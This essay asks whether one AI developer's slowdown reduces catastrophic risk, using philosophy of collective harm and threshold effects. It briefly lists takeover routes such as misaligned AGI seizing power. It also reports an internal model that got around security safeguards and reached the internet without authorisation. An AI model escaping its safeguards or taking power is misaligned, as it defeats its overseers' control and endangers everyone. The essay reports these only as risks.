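# Whether One AI Developer's Restraint Changes the Risk of Catastrophe

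## What does it mean for one AI developer to hold back?

A frontier developer, or lab, is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the most capable level. The leaders of several frontier developers believe that their work may contribute to a catastrophe, but also that their rivals will continue if they stop. Restraint means a developer's choice to go slower or do less than it could, at some disadvantage to itself. Some people think one developer's restraint reduces the danger in these circumstances, while others think it doesn't, because someone else soon builds the same system and the developer has only given up its position among the leading developers.

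In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research across the field. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is good evidence of how insiders see the pressure on them, but weaker evidence about what a lone slowdown would do, since competition might prevent a company from pausing even if its pause would make everyone safer.

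### The developers and the dangers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices, covers nine leading developers. Five belong to American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as the four biggest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives Anthropic and OpenAI equal scores and calls the frontier a two-horse race.

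*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that in early December 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was about three months behind the public frontier. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the best American open-weight model comes from Amazon. Neither company is among the nine, so more companies could replace a developer that stops than the usual list includes.

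Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names the loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Not all of these would be catastrophes in the sense that matters here. Catastrophic risk is the probability of a disaster on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control over AI, or extinction. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put the line at 100 million deaths or something of comparable moral weight. They describe five ways of reaching it, most of them involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain:

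- AGI with goals at odds with human values takes power.
- A person or group in control of obedient AGI uses it to dominate the world.
- A state goes to war to stop an adversary from getting AGI.
- Rapid AI progress causes one disruption after another until societies can no longer recover.
- People hand over power to AI systems bit by bit under competitive pressure, though each system does what its users intend.

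A single developer can make a takeover by its own models less likely by training and testing them more carefully. It has much less influence over whether one state attacks another, and almost none over how fast thousands of other firms come to rely on AI.

### Kinds of restraint

A developer that pauses training delays its next system. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in late 2026 Anthropic delayed pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data, until at least January. The company's existing models keep running during such a pause. Its researchers can also keep looking for better methods to use when training resumes, so the developer may recover part of the lost time.

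A developer can hold back earlier in the process by slowing its research. Lotz describes a 14-day wait that Anthropic plans after training each model that "advances the frontier", before it uses the model for research on making future models more capable. The wait makes sense because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so delaying each model's use in research slows the development of later ones. For a developer that trained such a model every twelve weeks, two weeks would be a sixth of the cycle. Research would lose less time than that, since human researchers and older models would keep working during the wait.

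A developer can also finish a system and withhold it from the public. Eadicicco (2026) reports such a decision in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Withholding keeps the system away from criminals and careless customers, but it can still misbehave or escape the developer's control inside the company, and staff can use it to speed up their own research. According to Lotz, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

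A developer can move staff or computing power to safety work without delaying any product, though chips that are running safety experiments cannot train a new model at the same time. The developer hopes to make its own systems less dangerous and to publish methods that other companies will adopt. Outsiders find this kind of restraint hard to check. OpenAI once committed a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers and users intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and cite a report that it never kept the commitment.

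These choices can work against each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common argument for speed, which is that alignment research advances mainly when researchers have more capable models to study and to use as assistants. If so, a long pause in training would delay some of the safety work meant to justify it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, whereas current models give them plenty to study.

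Each kind of restraint can also be conditional or unconditional. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country halts without a matching promise from others. A conditional pause starts only if others also stop, or ends if they do not follow. The Future of Life Institute found that by June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models neared dangerous limits, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

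A country can hold back too. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal, Berkowitz reports. If Anthropic alone stops, another American company such as OpenAI can take over the work, but if the United States stops all its developers, only foreign ones can. Well-known advocates of a pause mostly ask for one that depends on others pausing too. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes two of them. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to stop that none falls behind. The computer scientist David Krueger proposes conditional pauses among companies, then between the United States and China, and then an international pause.

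### What a group causes and what one member changes

Philosophers studied this problem long before AI companies faced it. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes choices where enough people choosing one way would avoid or reduce a serious harm, but no single choice seems to make a difference. Everyday examples include driving and buying cheap clothes. A group can cause enormous harm together even when one member's choice has no effect on that harm.

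In *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, Venkatesh (2023) distinguishes two reasons why one member of a group might make no difference. The member's contribution may be too small to matter, like a drop of water shared among thirsty people. Or it may be large, but someone else would make it anyway, which Venkatesh calls pre-emption and illustrates with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them and learns that another scientist will take it if he refuses. If that scientist would certainly do equivalent work, George's refusal doesn't change the weapons programme, however important the job is.

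A frontier developer's position is much more like George's than a motorist's. Nobody thinks that training one of the world's most capable AI systems is too small an act to matter. The argument that the developer's restraint would make no difference rests almost entirely on replaceability, the degree to which others would do what the developer declines to do.

Replaceability comes in degrees, however, and George's story assumes that he is completely replaceable. Venkatesh makes the point with carbon emissions. Someone who emits one tonne less probably reduces the world's total by less than a tonne, because others burn some of the fuel instead, but the reduction is unlikely to be zero. The expected difference is what counts, meaning the change an act makes to each possible outcome, weighted by how likely that change is. If rivals replaced nine tenths of what a developer gave up, the remaining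 tenth would still count, and preventing a tenth of a very large danger may matter a great deal.

A safer lab that pauses may also leave the future in the hands of a more reckless one, a worry Time described in 2023. Amodei starts from a similar thought in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and argues that a careful company can lower the overall risk by being in the race, because competitors adopt its published safety methods and copy practices that attract good staff. He admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz gives this acceleration more weight in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices, and he considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate.

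Both writers assume that one company's conduct changes what other companies do. Anyone who accepts this about a company that builds AI needs a special reason to think that its rivals would carry on as before if it stopped.

### Risk that builds up over time

So far the danger has looked like a single event that one developer or another sets off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the risks are not one-shot: catastrophe could strike at different stages of AI development, including long after the first AGI. A hazard, the rate at which catastrophe may strike per unit of time, describes this better than a single throw of the dice. Added up over a period, it gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability that catastrophe strikes at some point in the period is

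1 − e^(−H),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718…

Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. Then H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because later months add risk only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

A delay lowers the eventual risk only if it shortens the dangerous period or reduces the hazard within it. If a developer postpones the dangerous year by a month and nothing else changes, people gain a month of safety, but H for that year is still 0.12. If researchers used the extra month to halve the hazard to 0.5 percent, H would fall to 0.06 and the probability of catastrophe to about 6 percent. Amodei argues for slowing down on this basis, saying that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce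 the risk, provided that developers use it to advance alignment.

### Safety, duty and self-interest

Public debate often fails to separate whether restraint lowers the risk, whether morality requires it and whether it serves the developer's interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write out the payoffs that this view assumes, using numbers that only rank the outcomes.

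| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer holds back** | 3 for each | 0 for the developer, 4 for the rival |
| **Developer races** | 4 for the developer, 0 for the rival | 2 for each |

Racing gives a developer a higher payoff whatever its rival does: 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. But if both race, each gets only 2, less than the 3 each would get if both held back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think that racing endangers the winner too and that a rival's decision to race depends partly on one's own. Even if the payoffs were right, they would show only what is in the developers' interest, because the table leaves out the rest of humanity, who also bear the risk.

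Restraint can also benefit a developer without making anyone safer. When the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, the former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. In a post that Berkowitz quotes, he wrote that their call was otherwise "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies being regulated.

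The moral question of whether to hold back is broader than the question of whether doing so changes the risk. Nefsky separates instrumental reasons, which concern an act's influence on the outcome, from non-instrumental ones, such as what the act expresses or which group it makes someone part of. A chemist might refuse to make weapons for a non-instrumental reason even if the refusal saved nobody. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises another moral objection, in a thought experiment about companies that mistreat digitally emulated human minds and excuse it by saying they must keep up with competitors. If every company acts on this excuse, together they create the competition that each of them cites. This is a serious objection to what the companies do as a group, but it doesn't show that any one of them would end the competition by dropping out.

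### The inefficacy argument

The reply that "someone else will build it anyway" compresses several claims. Spelled out for a single developer, it runs as follows:

1. If the developer holds back, its rivals will do the work that it declines to do.
2. They will do it so soon that the delay leaves no useful time to make AI safer.
3. The work will be at least as dangerous in their hands as in the developer's.
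4. While the rivals are at work, the developer's own systems add nothing to the danger. They do not take the world over a threshold, and they bring no separate chance of disaster.
5. The developer's restraint will not lead any rival or government to be more careful.
6. Therefore, the developer's restraint does not lower the probability of catastrophe.
7. If an act does not lower the probability of catastrophe, the prospect of catastrophe gives no reason to do it.
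8. Therefore, the prospect of catastrophe gives the developer no reason to hold back.

Premises 1 to 5 are claims about how the world works, and they must hold almost completely for the argument to succeed. If rivals replace most of the work, or respond only slightly, restraint has a small effect, and the developer must weigh that effect against what it would give up by holding back. Premise 3 can also support a stronger conclusion, that holding back may raise the risk if the rivals are much more reckless. Premise 7 is a moral claim, and someone could accept all the other premises and still reject it.

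## When harm begins at a threshold, does one contribution matter?

One premise of the inefficacy argument is that the developer's work will not push the world past a threshold. Philosophers have studied thresholds mostly through the example of buying meat, which raises the same puzzle with simpler numbers. Supermarkets do not order chickens one at a time, so a shopper who leaves a chicken on the shelf probably does not change how many chickens farmers raise. But if enough shoppers did so, farmers would raise fewer.

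The philosopher Peter Singer once argued that every new vegetarian reduces the number of farmed animals by lowering demand for meat. In *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* (1980), he accepts his critics' point that the industry may not respond to losing one customer among millions, but argues that there must be some larger loss to which it would respond. Suppose that farmers raise 100,000 fewer chickens a year for every 10,000 people who become vegetarians, and that nothing changes until the 10,000th person joins. Each person then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their likely effects on welfare, gives this chance the same weight as the certainty of saving ten.

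*The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* (Budolfson, 2018) quotes a similar argument that Alastair Norcross made in 2004. Norcross supposes that the industry responds only when 10,000 people, who each eat 25 chickens a year, give up chicken. Each person then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year, so the expected number spared is 25, the same number that person would have eaten.

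### The butcher and the 25th chicken

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan 2011) gives the most detailed version, calling threshold cases "triggering cases". Kagan imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but every 25th leads to the suffering and death of 25 more birds. Customers don't know whether theirs will be the 25th purchase, so as far as they can tell, each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

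Kagan then corrects a mistake in this first version. Suppose that 67 people buy a chicken in one day, so the butcher orders two crates. The 50th customer triggers the second crate, but if that customer had walked past, the next one would have triggered it instead. Nobody's purchase made a difference, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. But if exactly 50 people buy, every purchase makes a difference, because the butcher would not have ordered the second crate if any one of them had stayed away. Whether a purchase matters therefore depends on the final total, not on the customer's place in the queue. Similarly, the company that trains the first dangerous AI system may be like the 50th customer of 67, with others close enough behind to do the same thing.

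The correction leaves the arithmetic unchanged, because one total in 25 is an exact multiple of 25. In general,

expected difference = probability of being pivotal × harm triggered.

If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, each purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order, so its expected harm is one chicken whatever T is. This equals the average harm, which is the total harm divided by the number of purchases. Kagan's customer can therefore estimate the harm without knowing the size of a crate.

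The probability is 1/T only if the customer considers every possible distance between the final total and the next threshold about equally likely. This condition is easier to meet than it may seem. Suppose a customer expects the others to buy about 150 chickens, and the customer's uncertainty follows a bell curve. Even if the curve's standard deviation (a measure of spread) is only half a crate, or 12.5 chickens, the customer's chance of being pivotal is within 2 percent of 1 in 25.

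Kagan accepts that more precise knowledge can defeat the argument. If a customer had proof that exactly 66 other people would buy chicken today, the customer would know that a 67th purchase was harmless. Singer likewise limits his claim to people who have "no idea" whether their decision is the one that matters.

Kagan also mentions simpler cases, in which each person has a separate probability of triggering the harm, whatever the others do. An AI developer is in this position if its own system might escape control. That part of the risk does not depend on how many other developers there are or how close they are to any threshold.

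### What a known buffer does

Budolfson thinks people often know enough to defeat the argument, and gives the example of Richard, who sells paper T-shirts. Richard prints 20,000 shirts at the start of each month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and a neighbour has burned the unsold ones. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to give each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts to be printed, for an expected effect of one shirt. But a customer who knows Richard's sales record can be almost certain that this month's total will not be 18,001.

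Suppose monthly sales to other customers follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, so about 95 percent of months fall between 14,000 and 16,000. A purchase is pivotal only if exactly 18,000 other people buy, which is six standard deviations above the centre. The table compares this customer with others who know less or are nearer the threshold.

| Customer's estimate of other sales | Chance of being pivotal | Expected extra shirts |
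|---|---|---|
| No idea how close the threshold is | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| 15,000, standard deviation 2,000 | 1 in 15,400 | 0.3 |
| 15,000, standard deviation 1,000 | 1 in 226,000 | 0.02 |
| 15,000, standard deviation 500 | 1 in 82 billion | 0.00000006 |
| 18,000, standard deviation 500 | 1 in 1,250 | 4 |

The three middle rows have the same buffer of 3,000 shirts, and the expected effect falls sharply only as the customer becomes more certain of that buffer. Budolfson therefore stresses the reliability of buffers more than their size. The last row shows that good information can also make a purchase matter more than average, if it indicates that the threshold is close.

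The smallest of these figures depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes months with extreme sales almost impossible. Suppose instead that the customer allows a 1 percent chance that sales depart from the usual pattern and land anywhere between 10,000 and 30,000. The chance of being pivotal is then at least 1 in 2 million, and the expected effect is about 0.0025 shirts, which is still small but about 40,000 times larger than before.

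A similar example involving food gives a less extreme result. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) takes it from the philosopher Andrew Chignell, who imagines a restaurant chain that orders a million chickens a month. Every month for ten years, customers have bought between 19.9 million and 20 million of its sandwiches. If sales ever fall below 19.9 million, the chain will order 5,000 fewer chickens. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying 20 sandwiches, which use up one chicken, still has an expected effect of more than 0.08 chickens. A buffer with a ten-year record therefore reduces the expected harm to about a twelfth of a chicken's suffering. That harm may well outweigh the pleasure of 20 sandwiches, though a hundred-year record would reduce it further.

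Budolfson believes that real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Wholesalers and supermarkets regularly sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants, and this slack can absorb a small change in sales before it reaches a farm. The harm triggered may also be smaller than Kagan assumes. Many American ranchers raise as many cattle as their land, permits and budgets allow, so they would hardly grow or shrink their herds even if one shopper moved the price by a cent. Budolfson finds the same insensitivity in electricity, where producers cannot detect one household turning off its lights. If he is right, the chance of being pivotal falls without a matching rise in the pivotal act's effect, and the average effect is a poor guide to the effect of one more act.

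### Do buyers know where the threshold is?

Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that a buffer moves a threshold without removing it. If a wholesaler can sell surplus meat for pet food, demand has to fall further before the wholesaler orders less, but Hedden expects the eventual cut to be larger too. The expected effect of one purchase drops sharply only for someone who knows roughly where the new threshold lies and how many other people will buy. Richard's customer, in Budolfson's example, knows both because Budolfson supplies the figures. Hedden has no idea how many chickens people eat worldwide each year, and doubts that even industry experts could locate the thresholds.

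*Against Inefficacy Objections*, by the economist Steven McMullen and the philosopher Matthew Halteman (2018), examines what kind of buffer would support Budolfson's argument. It describes an egg producer who restocks a warehouse only when it is nearly empty. The warehouse is a buffer, but it works like a very large crate, and a customer who cannot see inside has no reason to think it is full. Other slack is permanent, such as spoilage that would cost too much to prevent. Shops throw away the same amount whether demand is high or low, so this waste does not absorb the effect of anyone buying less. Unsold meat on a supermarket shelf might even be a sign that the manager is about to cut the next order.

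Ranchers' habits are weaker evidence than they seem because they only show what happens in the short run. McMullen and Halteman agree that most farmers carry on when prices dip, but they say that those who are barely breaking even may lose a contract, switch to other work or sell their land. Hedden adds that lower profits this year leave ranchers with less money to raise cattle next year. One shopper is very unlikely to cause any of this, but the expected-difference reply is about unlikely, large effects like these.

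Hedden accepts that Budolfson's argument could work if somebody deliberately keeps the total far from the threshold, because a person could then know that the two are far apart without knowing either one. Richard does this by printing far more shirts than he expects to sell. Hedden doubts that it happens in the chicken market, where many producers act independently and none controls the total. Supermarkets keep spare stock, but they also revise their orders as sales change, whereas Richard prints the same number every year.

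Another doubt is that a buffer is reliable only as long as total consumption stays stable or predictable, as Chappell (2020) observes in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*. People considering giving up meat for moral reasons have grounds to wonder how many others are considering it too, so they should be less confident that demand will stay in its usual range.

### Evidence from the chicken market

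Economists have estimated how production responds to large changes in demand. Isaacs and colleagues cite a figure of 0.76 for chicken, which means that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The extra demand raises the price, so some other customers buy less, which offsets about a quarter of the change.

To estimate the effect of one purchase from the effect of a million, Isaacs and colleagues add up the expected effects of the first extra purchase, the second and so on. The sum has to be 760,000, so the purchases cannot all have expected effects below 0.76. A particular purchase should have an expected effect of about that size unless the shopper has some reason to think it is much less likely to matter than most of the others. An employee who knows a shop's sales and ordering policy might have such a reason, but ordinary customers usually don't.

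In the T-shirt example, 5,000 extra customers in one month would almost certainly cause Richard to print 5,000 more shirts, an average of one each. But nearly all of the expected effect would come from purchases around the 3,000th extra one, and the first would have almost none. The economic estimate therefore refutes the claim that the market as a whole doesn't respond to customers, but applying it to a single purchase still depends on the shopper not knowing how close that purchase is to the threshold.

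McMullen and Halteman suggest that a realistic threshold for chickens is about 900 birds. A typical large grower produces about 329,000 chickens a year, so 900 is roughly one day's production, and the threshold would be that size if the smallest change a distributor can make is to delay a delivery by one day. A customer would then have a 1 in 900 chance of affecting 900 chickens. This calculation assumes the even odds, so it does not settle the dispute with Budolfson. McMullen and Halteman also expect production to follow demand almost one for one in the long run, which is higher than the 0.76 estimate, though they acknowledge that long-run responses are hard to measure.

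In *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding*, Barrett and Raskoff judge that such attempts to show that individual vegans have an effect are unsuccessful or at best inconclusive. But the evidence suggests that an ordinary shopper's expected effect is closer to one chicken than to none. Budolfson has shown that the result depends on the market and on what the shopper knows, but not that ordinary shoppers know what Richard's customers know.

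### Why votes are different

Elections fit Budolfson's objection better, because voters can tell from polls roughly how far they are from the threshold. In an election with a million voters, forecasters might be able to predict the winning margin to within a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the polls are level, one vote raises its candidate's chance of winning by about 1 in 50,000, twenty times one in a million. If one candidate leads by ten points, the increase is about 1 in 13 billion. Hedden accepts that a vote in such a one-sided race may have too little expected value to be worth casting, but thinks a vote in a close race with huge stakes can be worth it.

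McMullen and Halteman also point out that a vote in a decided election cannot count towards the next one, whereas an unsold chicken stays in stock and brings the shop slightly closer to ordering less next time. Budolfson rules this out in the T-shirt case by making the shirts so flimsy that unsold ones fall apart within a month. An AI developer's contribution is more like the chicken in this respect, since research results and trained models remain available for later work.

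Chappell notes that uncertainty about which candidate would be better is a separate argument against voting, since it would apply even to someone whose vote was certain to decide the election. The same confusion can arise in debates about AI. A critic who thinks slower development would be worse for the world believes that a developer's restraint has a bad effect, not that it has no effect.

### Thresholds that others soon cross anyway

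Some totals keep rising, unlike a day's sales or the votes in an election. In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky reports Budolfson's objection about one such total, greenhouse gases. Suppose that a drive to work happens to push the atmosphere past a level at which floods become worse. Without that drive, billions of other people would have pushed it past the same level a tiny fraction of a second later, so the drive was not pivotal in any useful sense, even though it triggered the crossing.

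One response is that the weather is chaotic, so even a tiny change in timing could alter where a storm strikes. Nefsky replies that such a change is as likely to prevent harm as to cause it, so the possibilities cancel out. A better response is that emissions may one day peak and then decline. If they peaked exactly at a threshold, skipping any one earlier drive would have kept them below it. Nefsky accepts that this gives a single drive some chance of mattering, but thinks the chance is extremely small.

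The delay one actor can cause is less likely to be negligible for AI. A motorist delays the rise in emissions by far less than a second, whereas a leading developer might delay a dangerous capability by weeks or months.

### How large an effect is large enough?

Even a correct estimate of the expected difference does not settle what someone should do, because it has to be weighed against the cost of holding back. Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, write the comparison as an inequality. Refraining is the better choice if

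probability of triggering the harm × size of the harm > benefit given up.

Aylsworth and Pham apply the threshold argument to an imagined company that makes chocolate mousse with an ingredient taken from tortured puppies. If the company tortures one puppy for every ten orders, buying the mousse is clearly wrong. If it tortures one for every 100,000 orders, the risk is about the same as an average American driver's risk of killing someone in the next month, which people accept without much thought. Aylsworth and Pham find similar differences between real foods. One steer provides about 4,560 small burgers, so a person who eats one a week for thirty years will probably never make a difference to a steer, while a chicken feeds only two or three people. They conclude that the threshold argument cannot support a general rule against eating factory-farmed meat.

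This is a fair objection to a universal rule, but it does not show that single acts have less effect than the average. If one puppy suffers for every 100,000 orders, the average effect of an order is only a hundred-thousandth of a puppy's suffering. The example shows that some average effects are too small to outweigh a benefit. If a harm is severe enough, even a much-reduced chance of causing or preventing it can matter. Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, buying one is wrong even if it causes only an expected 0.01 of a chicken to suffer. By the same arithmetic, a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people is worth an expected 1,000 lives.

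Hedden also describes a case where such multiplication fails. Infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them flip it. One more flip can never turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so each person's chance of being pivotal is zero. This case has little practical importance, because only finitely many people contribute to real harms. Harms that grow too gradually to have a clear threshold are more common and need a different treatment.

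### Conditions to check

The expected-difference reply gives one act roughly the average effect only under certain conditions, and each can be checked against a real case:

1. The final total might stop just short of a level at which the harm grows. If other people would soon cross that level anyway, the act changes only the timing.
2. The actor is unsure how far the total is from the threshold, by at least about half the usual gap between thresholds. Past records, forecasts and inside knowledge can all reduce this uncertainty.
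3. Nobody deliberately keeps the total away from the threshold, as Richard does by printing more shirts than he can sell.
4. The harm triggered is large in proportion to the number of contributions it takes to trigger it.
5. Other people do not make up for the missing contribution.

A frontier developer meets the second condition because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it can cause a catastrophe. The developer has few enough rivals to follow their progress closely, so it knows much more about the other contributors than a shopper does, but uncertainty about the threshold satisfies the condition just as well as uncertainty about the total. Whether the developer meets the first and fifth conditions is more doubtful, because rivals may soon do the work it declines.

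## If an act makes no difference, is there still a reason not to do it?

The argument from expected difference works only if there is some chance, however small, that a single act changes the outcome. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described two cases in which there seems to be no such chance. Nefsky uses both in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. In Harmless Torturers, a thousand people each turn the dial of an electric shock machine up by one notch. One notch adds too little current for the victim to feel, but after a thousand notches the victim is in agony. Each torturer can point out that the victim would apparently have suffered just as much without their turn.

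In Drops of Water, ten thousand people lie in the desert in painful thirst. Ten thousand others each have a pint of water and can pour it into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the thirsty. A single pint gives each thirsty person an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, or about one drop. Nobody can feel the effect of a drop, but all the pints together would end the suffering.

In Parfit's imperceptible-difference cases, each contribution seems too small for anyone to notice, but together they do serious harm or good. Some dangers of AI could build up this way. If people gradually hand over power to AI systems, one company's product may make no noticeable difference to how much control humans keep. Parfit's cases also led philosophers to look for reasons that do not depend on making a difference. Such reasons might apply to a developer whose rivals would do all of its work if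 it stopped.

### Can steps too small to feel add up to agony?

One answer is that a harm can be real even if nobody notices it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover defended this view in a 1975 paper (published in Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later they return with moral doubts, and each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. The villagers lose their whole lunch again, but no bandit has taken enough from any villager for the villager to notice. Glover thinks it absurd to conclude that the bandits did no harm. By his principle of divisibility, if 100 such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it.

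Kagan doubts that this works for pain. A missing bean is a loss whether or not its owner notices, but pain is bad because of how it feels, and it is hard to see how it could get worse without feeling worse. Kagan argues instead that Parfit's torturers are impossible as described:

1. When nobody has turned the dial, the victim feels no pain and, if asked, says so.
2. If two neighbouring settings feel exactly the same, the victim gives the same answer at both.
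3. Suppose that every setting feels exactly like its neighbours.
4. Then the victim reports no pain at setting 1, and therefore none at setting 2, and so on up to setting 1,000.
5. But at setting 1,000 the victim is in agony and says so.
6. Therefore, at least one setting feels different from the one before it.

The victim's answer can shift gradually from "no" to "yes". Kagan suggests that someone who reported mild discomfort ten times in a hundred at one setting might report it eleven times at the next. The victim might also notice no difference when comparing settings 66 and 67 directly, but notice a difference between 67 and no current at all, and none between 66 and no current.

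If Kagan is right, all collective harms are threshold cases, though some have many tiny thresholds. Write P(k) for the victim's pain after k notches. The total pain is the sum of the steps:

P(1,000) − P(0) = [P(1) − P(0)] + [P(2) − P(1)] + … + [P(1,000) − P(999)].

If none of the 1,000 notches changed how the victim feels, turning the dial through all of them wouldn't either. Suppose that only 20 do, each adding a twentieth of the agony. A torturer who has no idea how many others will turn the dial has a 1 in 50 chance of causing one of these changes, so the expected harm is 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000 of the agony. Glover's principle also assigns each torturer 1/1,000, but Kagan reaches that figure without assuming that there are pains nobody feels.

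Nefsky replies that Kagan's reasoning has the same form as the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing all the grains plainly does. As Venkatesh summarises the reply, philosophers have to confront this paradox and cannot simply use it to refute an opponent. "In pain" and "less thirsty" may be vague in the way that "heap" is, so that no single notch puts a person in pain and no single drop makes a person less thirsty.

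Kagan and Nefsky agree that the victim starts without pain and ends in agony. Kagan rejects the assumption that all neighbouring settings feel the same. Nefsky in effect keeps it, but rejects the step-by-step reasoning from no pain at the first setting to no pain at the last. The sum above would not persuade her, because it assumes that the victim's pain has an exact level at every setting.

Kagan thinks the paradox of the heap is about when to use a word. Removing one grain may leave a heap that still counts as a heap but looks slightly smaller. Chappell develops this answer in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) with the example of an overfished lake. There may be no exact point at which the fish population stops being "healthy", but each fish caught (or every few) makes it a bit harder for the population to recover. Chappell thinks the same is true of experiences. "Looks red"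 and "sounds loud" have fuzzy boundaries because they are rough descriptions, but the experiences themselves are not vague.

Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees with Nefsky that Kagan's argument has serious shortcomings, but finds that the best theories of vagueness still support its conclusion. On the epistemic view, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. In three-valued logic, some statements are neither true nor false, so there is a first notch at which "the victim is in pain" stops being false. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of drawing the boundary. Each way sets a threshold, so it is true that a threshold exists, even though no particular notch is definitely the threshold.

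Kagan's conclusion therefore seems more likely to be right than his proof, and a torturer should treat the dial as having hidden thresholds. This answers the objection "my contribution is too small to matter", but not the objection that another person would make the same contribution anyway.

### What people do together

Parfit proposed that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The torturers together cause agony, so each of them acts wrongly. The principle also seems right when each act alone would have been enough to cause the harm. If two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed the victim, neither shot makes a difference, but the principle implies that both assassins act wrongly because together they kill the victim.

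It is hard to say which acts belong to the set. A torturer could object that if his turn of the dial changes nothing, it is not part of what harms the victim. Nefsky reports that Parfit tried to solve this problem with further principles, but later admitted that they excluded the acts he wanted to include.

Giving each member of the group an equal share of the total does not solve the problem. Kagan takes an example from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, though four would have been enough. Equal shares would credit each rescuer with five lives. The fifth rescuer, who was not needed, would then seem right to stay with the group and let someone die elsewhere.

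The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases complicity on intention. On his view, as Nefsky describes it, people who intend to do their part in a shared project take part in a collective action and are accountable for what the group does. Suppose two friends go on a picnic, and one ruins a flower bed by spreading the blanket on it while the other fetches the drinks. It seems right that both owe the gardener some response, although only one did the damage.

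But the friend who fetched the drinks did nothing wrong, so being accountable for a harm does not mean that a person ought to have acted differently. Nefsky also doubts that every torturer is complicit in Kutz's sense. Someone who turns the dial for fifty dollars, knowing that it will not affect the pain, may not intend to contribute to torture. Many harms also involve no shared project. Drivers are not working together to warm the climate, nor are competing AI developers to endanger the world. Complicity applies better to an engineer who joins a lab's project than to a lab competing with others.

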